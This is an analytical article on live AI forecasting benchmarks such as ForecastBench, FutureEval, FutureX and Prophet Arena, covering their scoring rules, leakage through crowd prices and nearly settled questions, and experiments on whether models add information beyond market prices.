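In a live test, models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak in as they can in a backtest. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *ForecastBench* this way to avoid "any possibility of data leakage", and Metaculus calls its live FutureEval tests "guaranteed leak-proof". These claims cover outcomes but not crowd prices, and some questions in live tests are much closer to settled than they look.

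### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Its software updates a bank of questions every night and draws a new set every two weeks. Since a relaunch in autumn 2025, each set has had 250 market and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people have already made forecasts. The software creates the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, such as economic statistics, share prices, and figures from Wikipedia and a database of armed conflict.

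In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from a September 2025 round. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Questions written from news reports can favor records that fall. Templates like this avoid that problem because the software generates questions just as readily about records that stand.

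ForecastBench's software draws each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people on the same questions. AI developers get the set only at midnight UTC on the due date and have 24 hours to submit, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The short window makes it impractical for a person to fill in the answers by hand.

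When the software draws the set, it also records a freeze value for each question. For a market question, this is the crowd forecast on that day. For a dataset question, it is a relevant figure, such as a chess player's current rating. In the July 2024 round, one question asked whether the French town of Abbeville would be warmer on a later date than on 21 July, the day forecasts were due. The freeze value was 17.95°C, the town's average temperature on or shortly before 12 July. It gives a forecaster an idea of the usual temperature there but doesn't reveal the temperature on 21 July, the baseline for the question.

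ForecastBench has had two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools and doesn't show them the crowd forecast on market questions. The tournament leaderboard accepts any method, including search and combinations of models, and supplies the freeze value. A third, preliminary leaderboard ranks new entries on dataset questions alone, usually about ten days after submission.

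A new entry appears on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. The institute's own check found that even after 50 days, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. So the wait removes the worst of the noise, but a difference of a few places still means little.

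Originally, a model that skipped a market question received the crowd forecast from the due date, so that nobody would gain an advantage by collecting prices from the market sites. But a model could then do well on a question by not answering it. By August 2026, according to Dominus, an entry had to answer 95% of the questions, and the software filled any gaps with a forecast of 50%.

More changes were due in autumn 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, announced a new survey of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasting records. The existing human results date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a single round. The institute also planned new dataset questions and questions about quantiles, such as the value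 a quantity has a 95% chance of staying below. It told Dominus that it also intended to retire the baseline leaderboard, which would end its ranking of market forecasts made without a supplied price.

### Difficulty and the Brier Index

Models that enter ForecastBench in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. On the tournament leaderboard, the software corrects for this by subtracting the market's own squared error from the forecaster's on every market question:

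adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

Here p is the forecast, m is the market price on the due date, and y is the outcome. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on a question where the market scores 0.30 gets −0.10, while one who scores 0.04 where the market scores 0.01 gets +0.03. Lower is better, so the first forecaster did better despite the larger raw error. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price on every question would get zero.

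Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, from the scores of everyone who answered. It can compare forecasters who had no questions in common through others whose questions overlapped with theirs. For example, it compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters entirely through AI models that shared questions with both.

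In the institute's simulations, ranking by adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market price is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. A set with many such questions therefore makes most entries look better than they are, but correcting for the mix of questions changed the adjusted score on the superforecasters' set by only 0.0006.

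Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, and one who always says 50% has an index of 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3 and 100 × (1 − 0.3) is 70. The index doesn't measure how often a forecaster is right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

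The square root also enlarges differences near the top of the scale. Lowering the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7 points to the index, while lowering it from 0.04 to 0.03 adds 2.7.

Forecasters don't always maximise their expected index by reporting what they believe. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that they do, and a reader pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely would therefore get the highest expected index by saying 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking, because sorting averages by the index gives the same order as sorting them by the Brier score.

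An adjusted score can be negative, so the software adds a constant before taking the square root. The constant is the market's average squared error over all the market questions in the pool, and it changes as more of them resolve. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' raw score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. In August 2026 the constant was 0.0769. Adding it to their adjusted score gave 0.0596, for an index of 75.6. Their index had been 80.3 in April, and it fell because the market's average error rose by more than a third, while their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. Index values from different months are therefore not comparable as measures of skill.

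### FutureEval

Metaculus has run contests for AI forecasters since July 2024 and now groups them under the name FutureEval. One main part is a leaderboard, for which Metaculus runs each model with the same short prompt and usually the same news search service, AskNews. The other is a tournament, held three times a year, in which outside developers compete with their own bots for a $50,000 prize pool.

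Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Slightly more than half of the 297 scored questions had yes-or-no answers, and the rest asked for a probability distribution over numbers or over a list of options. Metaculus staff write some questions for the tournament, and others come from the main Metaculus site. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* describes a plan to take most questions from the main site so that bots could be compared with the community there. Metaculus (2026) announced the same two sources for the summer tournament.

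Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, also answered 99 of the spring questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus has shortened the bots' window over time. It was 24 hours in 2024, according to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. By early 2025, questions opened at random times, when a developer might be asleep and unable to improve the bot's answer, and some closed after an hour or two. *AI Forecasting Benchmark* explains this change as a way to enforce the rule against human help.

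To compare the two groups, Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their scores on the other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. If an event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the two teams gave to "no". With the bots at 80% and the professionals at 60%, the bots gain 29 points if the event happens and lose 69 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The main advantage over ForecastBench's comparison is that both teams answer the same questions, so the scores don't need to be adjusted for difficulty.

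Numeric questions create some smaller problems. The Metaculus software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst answers. Some developers also gained points on questions with whole-number answers by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which people can't easily do with the site's drawing tool. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices them.

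A bot may be able to find a crowd forecast even if it can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the 2024 contests, open questions displayed no community forecast, but the rules Metaculus published that year let bots use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on other platforms or on Metaculus itself. The basic rules Metaculus listed for spring 2026 ban human involvement and require each bot to explain its reasoning, but they don't ban looking up a crowd forecast. If a question is shared with the main site, a bot may be able to find the community forecast there, though not always in time, because Metaculus often hides it for a while after a question opens.

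### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX tests agents that search the web and use other tools. Its questions come from many kinds of website, and only some of them have a market price. The August 2026 questions in *Futurex Online* include whether the chip maker Analog Devices would report quarterly earnings of at least $3.00 a share and how many diabetes prescription items England would report for 2025/26. The prompt says approximately when the question will resolve. For the prescription question, the agent must give only the exact published number. Because agents can't express uncertainty, FutureX measures how often they get the answer right or nearly right, and its results can't be converted into Brier scores.

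Each agent also does its own research. Tao and colleagues point out that a live test of this kind therefore measures search and reasoning quality together. One agent may beat another because its search service returned a better page.

Prophet Arena, which researchers at the University of Chicago launched in 2025, takes its questions mainly from Kalshi. Chai and colleagues group it with FutureX as a benchmark with live web access, but in its original design the organisers do the searching. They give every model the same news reports and market data on each event, so differences in score reflect how the models use the evidence. The market data include the price, and the rules allow a model to copy it. Prophet Arena scores the probabilities with the Brier score and also calculates what a bettor who followed them would have earned. The betting measure rewards a model only for disagreeing with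 the price in the right direction.

| Benchmark | When forecasts are recorded | Search allowed | Crowd price | Human comparator | Scoring rule | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | In one 24-hour window every two weeks | None on the baseline leaderboard; any on the tournament leaderboard | Tournament entries get one about ten days old and can look up a newer one | Superforecasters and the public, both surveyed in July 2024 | Brier score adjusted for difficulty, shown as the Brier Index | Prices; nearly settled questions; scores that omit open questions |
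| FutureEval | While a question is open, 90 minutes in spring 2026 | Any; in-house bots mostly use AskNews | Professionals' forecasts hidden; other crowd forecasts can sometimes be found | Ten professionals on about 100 questions; the Metaculus community on others | Logarithmic scores relative to other forecasters | Prices and community forecasts; bots may have later news than professionals |
| FutureX | Before the resolution time in the prompt | Each agent searches for itself | Not in the published prompts; can be found if a market exists | No crowd forecast for every question | Correctness of the answer | Results published early; unequal search; prices |
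| Prophet Arena | While the market is open | Organisers search once for all models | Shown to every model | The market price | Brier score and simulated betting returns | The supplied price |

### Questions that are almost over

A live test uses questions that haven't resolved, but most of the answer can already be public. ForecastBench's round of 28 September 2025 included a question about whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September. By then, 118 of the 121 days had passed. A model with a search tool could count the casualties so far and forecast only the last three days, while a model without one had to forecast the whole period.

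Cases like this are common. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Some of these questions are about events that were always unlikely, but on any of them a forecaster can improve only slightly on the price unless the market is badly wrong.

FutureX's prescription question is different because the quantity was already fixed. The year 2025/26 ended in March 2026, five months before the question resolved, so the total only needed to be published. Estimating it from earlier monthly figures is a useful skill, but closer to research than to forecasting.

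The stated resolution time can also be too late, as it was for the Monaco Grand Prix in *OracleProto*'s backtest. Another FutureX question asked which temperature category the US weather service would assign to New Mexico in an outlook due on 20 August 2026. The prompt put the resolution at about midnight in China's time zone, which is noon in Washington, but the service normally publishes these outlooks at 8:30 in the morning, Washington time. An agent that ran in the three and a half hours between those times could have read the answer. Benchmarks can prevent this by recording all forecasts well before the earliest time the result could appear, and discarding any question that turns out to have been settled sooner.

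### Later forecasters know more

Even when the outcome is still unknown, a forecaster who answers later has more news. Across 3,175 resolved market questions in ForecastBench, the market price when the questions were frozen (the freeze value) had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date, about ten days later, scored 0.0767. Waiting improved the markets' score by 0.0076, more than twice the 0.0032 by which the GPT-5.4 agent of Cao and colleagues beat the Kalshi price.

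Entrants on the tournament leaderboard can have newer information than the people in the 2024 survey had. Karger and colleagues designed the schedule so that both groups would face "the same information environment" on the due date. But the superforecasters worked over nine days, and each member of the public filled in a single one-hour survey. Anyone who answered early and didn't return was using older news than a model that searched on the last day. For the Abbeville question, a model with web access on 21 July could look up that day's temperature, while someone who answered on 15 July had only a weather forecast. If the model found that 21 July was unusually hot, it could infer that a later date would probably be cooler.

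FutureEval's schedule also favors the bots. Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when a question closes, and every bot starts its research in the last 90 minutes before then. The professionals can revise their forecasts until the close, but those who don't come back to do so may be relying on news that is two or three days older. That gap makes little difference for most questions, but news from those days could settle a question about a court ruling expected that week.

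A tournament score can also combine results from several versions of a bot, because developers may replace the underlying model during the season. A high average therefore doesn't show how well any one version forecasts. Metaculus keeps its in-house bots unchanged for the whole season, so they are better for comparing models.

### The questions that have resolved so far

Scoring can reintroduce selection leakage, because a leaderboard can count only questions that have resolved, even though the question writers didn't know the answers. If the Mars question is scored before 2030, its answer must be yes, like the answer to the Sudan question in Halawi and colleagues' test set.

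Suppose the market gives ten such events 10% each and a model gives them 30%. If one happens early, the model's squared error on it is 0.49 and the market's is 0.81, so the model appears to be far ahead. For each event that never happens, the model's error will be 0.09 and the market's 0.01, but those results arrive only at the deadline. If no other event happens, the model's average error over all ten questions is 0.13, worse than the market's 0.09. Subtracting the market's error from the model's doesn't remove the bias, because both averages leave out the unresolved questions.

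The original ForecastBench had a partial defence. It provisionally scored unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, so an inflated probability for Mars would have worsened a model's score at once. But this rewarded agreement with the crowd, and a model that copied a recent price would have looked almost perfect on every open question. The market score now seems to use only resolved questions, since Dominus's calculation reproduces the superforecasters' published index from 57 of them. The superforecasters' survey had included 90 market questions, so about a third still didn't count after two years.

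In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment also objects that the results so far come disproportionately from short-range questions. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the objection follows from how the benchmark works, because a question counts only once its forecast period ends, which can take anywhere from a week to ten years.

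### Prices a search away

Live testing does not prevent a model from copying the crowd's price. The most useful price is even easier to get than in a backtest, because the market's website shows the current price when the model runs.

ForecastBench's freeze value therefore doesn't limit the information a tournament entry can use. Bastani and colleagues note that copying the supplied price is a poor strategy, since a model could submit the market price from the due date instead. Good Judgment suspects that some entrants already do this. The forecasts alone can't show whether they do. Dominus points out that a forecast close to the market price might come from the supplied value, a live search or independent reasoning, and outside teams don't have to publish their prompts.

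Blocking the market sites would only partly keep crowd prices out, because news articles quote them. To exclude them fully, a tester has to control everything the model reads or remove its search tool. Prophet Arena's organisers could do the first if they removed the market data from their package. ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard gives models no search tool, which also cuts them off from the news. Bastani and colleagues expect the distinction between their two leaderboards to blur as models begin to search for relevant markets without being told to.

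## What happens to the score when a model sees the market price?

Several research teams have tested models on the same questions with and without the market price. In three such experiments, the price improved the average score. In one, it raised models from barely beating a constant 50% forecast to scoring almost as well as the market. But the models that had the price and no search tool would have scored even better by submitting the price unchanged.

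### How the price reaches the model

The simplest way to show a model the market price is to put it in the prompt, as with ForecastBench's freeze value and Prophet Arena's market data. A model with a search tool can also find the price by opening the market's page.

A model can also see the market price in news articles. A preview of the Wisconsin primary that quoted the odds would have given the price to a model that never visited a betting site. Odds also appear on other sites that aren't prediction markets. Citing a summary of a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, Dominus notes the AI system's stated reliance on market trackers, presumably pages that publish the odds implied by trading.

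A model may also have learned the crowd's view in training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so the training data for a model built a year or two later could include both the odds and the arguments. Those odds would be out of date, but an old price can still be a good forecast on a slow-moving question. Two models with similar knowledge cutoffs may have been trained on different amounts of this material, which would distort a comparison between them.

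For their "price hidden" results, Alur and colleagues left the market price out of the prompt and blocked the web addresses of the largest prediction markets. The model could still find the price through smaller markets, news articles or market trackers, or remember it from training. The better of their two search services also answers questions directly, so it could state a price without giving a market's address.

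### The same questions with and without the price

Alur and colleagues tested forecasts with and without search, and with and without the market price in the prompt, on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The Brier score improved from 0.116 with neither to 0.103 with the price alone, 0.085 with search alone, and 0.075 with both. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 0.096.

The sample has only 76 questions, so a single forecast of 90% for an event that doesn't happen adds about 0.011 to the average score. That is roughly as much as seeing the price changed the score of the forecaster with search. The runs were also backtests, so later news could have improved the two scores with search.

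ForecastBench has much more data because it runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without. Dominus matched 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Both forecasts in a pair answer the same question, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 points on the Brier Index. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These models have no tools, so the price is also their only source of recent information. A model that can search should gain less from it.

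*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), an earlier version of the BLF paper, reports a similar comparison on 200 market questions from autumn 2025. Seeing the price improved the score by 10.8 index points for a model without search or other tools and by 7.1 points for the full agent.

The table shows results from the three experiments on the Brier Index, where higher is better, with the scores from Alur and colleagues converted to that scale. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the questions differ between rows and ForecastBench adjusts its index for question difficulty.

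| Forecaster | Price hidden | Price shown | Price submitted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, no search | 65.9 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, no tools | 51.5 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Murphy, no search or tools | 67.8 | 78.6 | 81.5 |
| Alur and colleagues, with search | 70.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Murphy, with search and tools | 77.1 | 84.2 | 81.5 |

In each of the first three rows, the model saw the market price but scored worse than the market. A model without search can adjust the price only by using what it learned in training, which is older than the price and which traders have probably already taken into account. If it moves each price by an amount d that is unrelated to the market's errors, its expected Brier score is the market's score plus the average of d². In the first row, the model's Brier score was 0.007 worse than the market's, which is what uninformative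 adjustments of about 8 percentage points would produce.

The forecasters with search scored better than the price, though whether any system does so reliably is a separate question that needs larger samples.

The price helped Murphy's models far more than it helped those of Alur and colleagues. One reason may be that the price was a much better forecast on Murphy's questions, with a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.096 on Alur and colleagues' questions. Most of the events in Murphy's questions were unlikely, and only about one in eight happened. Murphy's main model also had a stated training cutoff nine months before the first question, so the price reflected a lot of news that the model lacked.

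### A price the agent had to look up

Murphy's agent may have had access to market prices even in the runs that left them out of the prompt. In those runs, it still had a tool for looking up the price history of Polymarket and Manifold questions, which made up 170 of the 200 market questions. If the agent had used that tool well, showing it the current price should have added little.

The agent apparently didn't use the market price well. When Murphy switched off the specialised tools and left only web search, the score on market questions rose from 77.1 to 79.1. Murphy suggests that the model may not know how to interpret a series of past prices. A tester can't assume that a model with access to a price has used it. The 7.1-point gain may therefore partly come from giving the price in the prompt as a starting estimate, rather than leaving the agent to find and interpret it.

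The same runs allow a rough comparison between the price and later news. In one version, Murphy showed the agent the price and also moved the information cutoff to the present day, so that it could read reports of the outcomes. This version scored 14.0 points higher than the agent with neither advantage. The price accounted for 7.1 of those points, so the later news added 6.9. The news would probably have added more if the agent hadn't already had the price, because there was less error left to remove. Still, the price was public on the forecast date, and it improved the score about as much as the later news that backtests try to exclude.

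### Why search can look useless

A market price already contains much of what a search would find. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after 4 July, and the market's odds jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model that sees this price can give a good forecast without knowing about the announcement, which it would otherwise have to find.

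Two earlier studies, by Karger and colleagues and by Schoenegger and colleagues, found no evidence that search improved forecasts. Karger and colleagues' best forecaster had no search. Alur and colleagues think the market prices in the prompts partly explain these results. In their four-way comparison, showing the price improved the score by 0.013 and search improved it by 0.031, so the price alone gave about 42% of the improvement that search did.

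However, in the same comparison, search improved the score almost as much with the price shown (0.028) as with it hidden (0.031). Each improvement was about 27% of the error. If a visible price made search redundant, the improvement with the price shown should have been much smaller.

Murphy's results fit the explanation better. The full agent scored 9.3 index points higher than the model without search or tools when the price was hidden, and 5.6 points higher when it was shown. The improvement in Brier score shrank from about 0.051 to 0.021. Search still helped, but a tester with fewer questions could easily have missed the smaller effect.

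Poor search may also explain the earlier results. Alur and colleagues compared two search services and two ways of using them on the full ForecastBench question set. In the simpler method, the model writes three queries and then answers from the results. In the other, it reads the results of each search before deciding what to look for next.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
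| Weaker service, fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Weaker service, adaptive queries | 0.1182 |
| Better service, fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Better service, adaptive queries | 0.1140 |

The weakest combination improved the score by only 0.0013, and the earlier studies had used similarly simple methods. A team that tried only this combination would have concluded that search was nearly useless, however it handled prices.

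Search made the greatest difference in Alur and colleagues' live runs in August 2025, when they withheld prices and blocked the main market sites. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The sample probably exaggerates the typical benefit of search. These markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so recent news was likely to be decisive for many.

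### Signs of copying

In a statement quoted by Good Judgment, ForecastBench's managers wrote that several language models "simply copy" the market forecasts in their prompts. They reported that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecasts and the prices was half a percentage point.

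The correlation is the least informative of these figures. Suppose half of the prices in a test are 2% and the other half are 98%, and a model always answers 10% for the first group and 90% for the second. Its forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the prices, although none of them equals the market price. Many of ForecastBench's prices are close to 0% or 100%, so a model can get a high correlation by distinguishing near-certain events from near-impossible ones.

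Exact matches are stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the price. Two forecasters could easily both give 1% to a vaccine appearing next month, whereas a shared forecast of 37% would be less likely to be a coincidence. The statement that Good Judgment quotes doesn't break down the 26 matches by price.

Two forecasters can agree very closely even when they work independently. If both knew the true probability of every event, their forecasts would be identical. The better a forecaster is, the more its forecasts should resemble those of a good market.

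The live runs by Alur and colleagues show how hard it is to tell better forecasting from copying the market price. Most of the markets were still open when they scored the forecasts, so for those they measured the squared distance from the market price. The average was 0.0910 without search, a typical gap of about 30 percentage points, and 0.0522 with search, or about 23 points. They took the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasting, since the forecaster couldn't open the main market sites. That is plausible, because traders and the model were reading much of the same news. But some of the articles may have quoted the odds, and we can't tell from the distance how often that happened.

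For GPT-4.5, copying is still the more likely explanation. ForecastBench's own models typically scored 51.5 when they answered market questions without the price. A forecaster that weak is very unlikely to get within half a point of the market on half of the questions by its own reasoning. GPT-4.5 may be better than the typical model in those runs, but it would have to be far better. Comparing its forecasts on the same questions with and without the price would show how much of the agreement came from the prompt. Another test would be to give it a deliberately wrong price and see whether its forecast moves toward that price.

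Outside entries are harder to judge because ForecastBench has no matching runs of them without the price. Dominus counted how often the forecasts of leading entries came within half a percentage point of a market price. The share was 67% for an anonymous entry called red-lizard and 58% for another called blue-turtle. Some of this agreement must come from questions that were nearly settled. Dominus also notes that widening the half-point cutoff raises the shares steeply.

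Counting close matches can also miss copying. AIA Forecaster's last step multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3, because language models tend to stay too close to 50%. If an entrant applied the same correction to a copied market price of 70%, its forecast would be 81%. That is 11 points from the price, so it wouldn't count as a match, even though it contained no information except the price.

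### Should a test show the price or hide it?

Paleka and colleagues propose letting models see past prices openly, as human forecasters do, and scoring them only on how much they improve on the crowd's forecast. A model that copies the price gets no credit, and the tester doesn't have to find and block every page that might include it. Giving all the models the same price also removes much of the advantage of a model whose training data happened to include more old forecasts.

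The human results on ForecastBench support part of this argument. The superforecasters saw the freeze value on all 90 of their market questions, and some used it. According to Dominus, one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a more confident crowd. Comparing them with models that hadn't seen the price would put the models at a disadvantage.

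ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard already subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's, which is close to what Paleka and colleagues propose. But the leaderboard displays the result as a Brier Index, and a reader who sees a score of 68 can't tell that a program could have scored about 71 by copying the market price from the prompt. Dominus therefore wants ForecastBench to mark that score on the leaderboard as a "copier line". The line, like the index, would move as more questions resolve. The corresponding score for submitting the price from the due date fell from 76.3 in April 2026 to 72.3 in August.

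The case for hiding prices is that many useful questions have no market. Alur and colleagues warn that prices can mask differences in ability, which matters most when someone wants to know how a model will do where no price exists. Good Judgment similarly says that its clients often ask about new situations with little data, and that a score earned by copying a market doesn't measure how a model would handle them.

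Showing models the market price can hide differences between them. Suppose two models would give an event 20% and 50% on their own, and the market price is 40%. If each puts 80% of the weight on the price and 20% on its own view, their forecasts are 36% and 42%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 6, so a tester needs many more questions to find out which model is better. Scoring each model by how much it improves on the price doesn't restore the difference, because it subtracts the same market error from both scores.

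A tester can measure a model's edge over the market price without showing the model that price. Alur and colleagues did this in their live runs by withholding prices from the forecaster and later comparing its scores with the market's on closed questions. This keeps the model's forecasts separate from the market's while still using the market as a demanding standard. A model that can search may still find some prices.

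Testers can also choose questions that have no crowd forecast. Murphy did most of the early work on BLF with 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, partly because the lack of a crowd estimate made it easier to measure what search and reasoning contributed. However, testers then have no market score to compare with, and the model could still find a price for a related question on another site.

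Testing a model on each question with and without the market price, as ForecastBench does with its own models, measures how well it forecasts alone and how well it does when given a price. The extra cost is modest. Murphy estimates that testing one version of BLF on 400 questions, with five attempts at each, costs about $250.

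## Do AI forecasters know anything the market does not?

Seeing a market price improves most forecasters' scores, but it doesn't follow that they could improve the price in return. To find out, a tester has to look at the questions on which forecaster and price disagree. Let p be the forecast, m the market price and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The forecaster's squared error minus the price's squared error is

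(p − y)² − (m − y)² = (p − m)² − 2(p − m)(y − m).

A negative result means that the forecaster did better than the price. The first term on the right is a penalty for departing from the price, whatever the outcome. The second term depends on the price's error, y − m, and helps the forecaster when p − m has the same sign. A forecaster who copies the price has p − m = 0 and scores zero.

Suppose the price is 60% and the forecast is 70%. If the event happens, the result is 0.01 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.07, so the forecaster scores 0.07 better than the price. If it doesn't happen, the result is 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.13, so the forecaster scores 0.13 worse. The expected gain and loss are equal when the true chance is 65%, because 0.65 × 0.07 equals 0.35 × 0.13. The forecaster therefore beats the price, on average, only if the true chance is more than halfway from the price to the forecast. If the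 true chance is 63%, the forecaster is right that the price is too low but still scores worse, on average, than someone who copied it.

### Losing to the price and still improving it

The forecast in that last case contains information that the price lacks. A mixture of 70% of the price and 30% of the forecast gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63%, which is exactly right. The combination test applies this idea. If mixing a model's forecasts with the price is more accurate than the price alone, the model has added information, even if its forecasts alone are less accurate than the price.

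Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let A be the average of (p − m)² over many questions, and C the average of (p − m)(y − m). The best weight for the model is

w = C / A,

and at that weight the mixture's Brier score is better than the price's by w² × A. If w is above one half, the model also beats the price on its own. If w is between zero and one half, the model loses alone but improves the mixture. At zero, its departures have nothing to do with the price's errors, and the best use of the model is to ignore it.

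For example, if a model's forecast typically differs from the price by 20 percentage points, A is 0.04. If w is 0.3, the model alone scores 0.016 worse than the price, and the mixture scores 0.0036 better than the price.

A model can pass this test without having any information about the particular events. If traders generally overprice long shots, any forecaster who gives long shots low probabilities will improve the mixture. The tester can remove that effect by correcting the price for such biases before adding the model. A leak is harder to deal with. The price could not reflect news from after the forecast date, so a model that has seen some of that news will appear to have information that traders lacked.

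### MarketLiquid and a week of live forecasts

Alur and colleagues tested mixtures of the market price and their AIA Forecaster on MarketLiquid, their set of 322 markets about politics, economics and technology. They forecast each market on five dates, which gave 1,610 forecasts. The market price scored 0.1106, clearly better than the system's 0.1258. The best mixture, with a weight of 0.67 on the price and 0.33 on the system, scored 0.106. They tested each forecast with weights fitted to the others, so the mixture was not fitted directly to the answer it was tested on.

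The formula gives almost the same result. A weight of 0.33 and a deficit of 0.0152 imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, and that the mixture should score 0.1057. The weight also means that, on average, about a third of each difference was justified.

The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero. But the five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the interval is too narrow if the calculation treated them as independent. Leaks are a bigger concern, because learning the outcomes of about 13% of the questions would be enough to produce a weight of 0.33 even if the system's departures from the market price were otherwise worthless. Ten agents searched separately on each question, so even a low leak rate per search result could expose a fair share of the questions. Removing the leaks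 that the paper's judge had flagged barely changed the system's score on ForecastBench, which is somewhat reassuring, but the paper doesn't report the same check for MarketLiquid.

The markets were also less liquid than the name suggests. A market qualified with only 5,000 traded contracts, which at $1 each would pay out at most $5,000. The price in such a small market can lag behind the news, so a system that reads the day's news can improve on it without special judgment.

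On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, the system did better than the price, scoring 0.075 against 0.097 (lower is better). The best mixture of the two gave the system a weight of 0.87, but it scored 0.079 in the test, slightly worse than the system alone. The price in this comparison was the freeze value from ForecastBench's prompts, so a system with search had newer information. With 76 questions, the interval for the system's weight was also very wide, from 0.42 to 1.

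In the live test of August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 on the 64 markets that had closed, against 0.1111 for the price. Alur and colleagues say that the sample is too small to tell the two apart. On the markets still open, the system's forecast typically differed from the price by about 23 points. With gaps that large, the edge varies so much from question to question that an average over 64 questions has a standard error of about 0.02, nearly twice the observed edge of 0.011. Confirming an edge of that size would take something like 800 resolved markets.

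### What a company will say on its next earnings call

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses markets that should suit a language model. Kalshi lets people bet on whether a company will use a particular word during its next earnings call, where managers discuss quarterly results. The test covered 856 such markets from April to December 2025. A week before each call, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items.

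| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Model with the price included as one more fact | 0.1674 |
| Model told to start from the price and revise it | 0.1470 |
| Market price | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point helped a lot, yet the revised forecast was still worse than the price. Only the mixture did better, by 0.0010. (The paper once gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain larger, but its tables have 0.1402.)

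Kim and colleagues conclude that the model adds value to the market, but the gain is so small that it is weak evidence for this. The scores imply that the model's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 12 points, and the mixture's by less than 4. Even if the 856 markets had been independent, chance alone would shift the mixture's average edge by about 0.0009, roughly as much as the gain. They weren't independent, because they came from only 70 calls and an unusual quarter affects many words at once.

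The market did better in the clearest disagreements. In 70 cases the model and the price were on opposite sides of 50%, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. Kim and colleagues point out that the model did better in 17 of the 30 cases in which the price was between 50% and 60%, but that is about what chance would produce.

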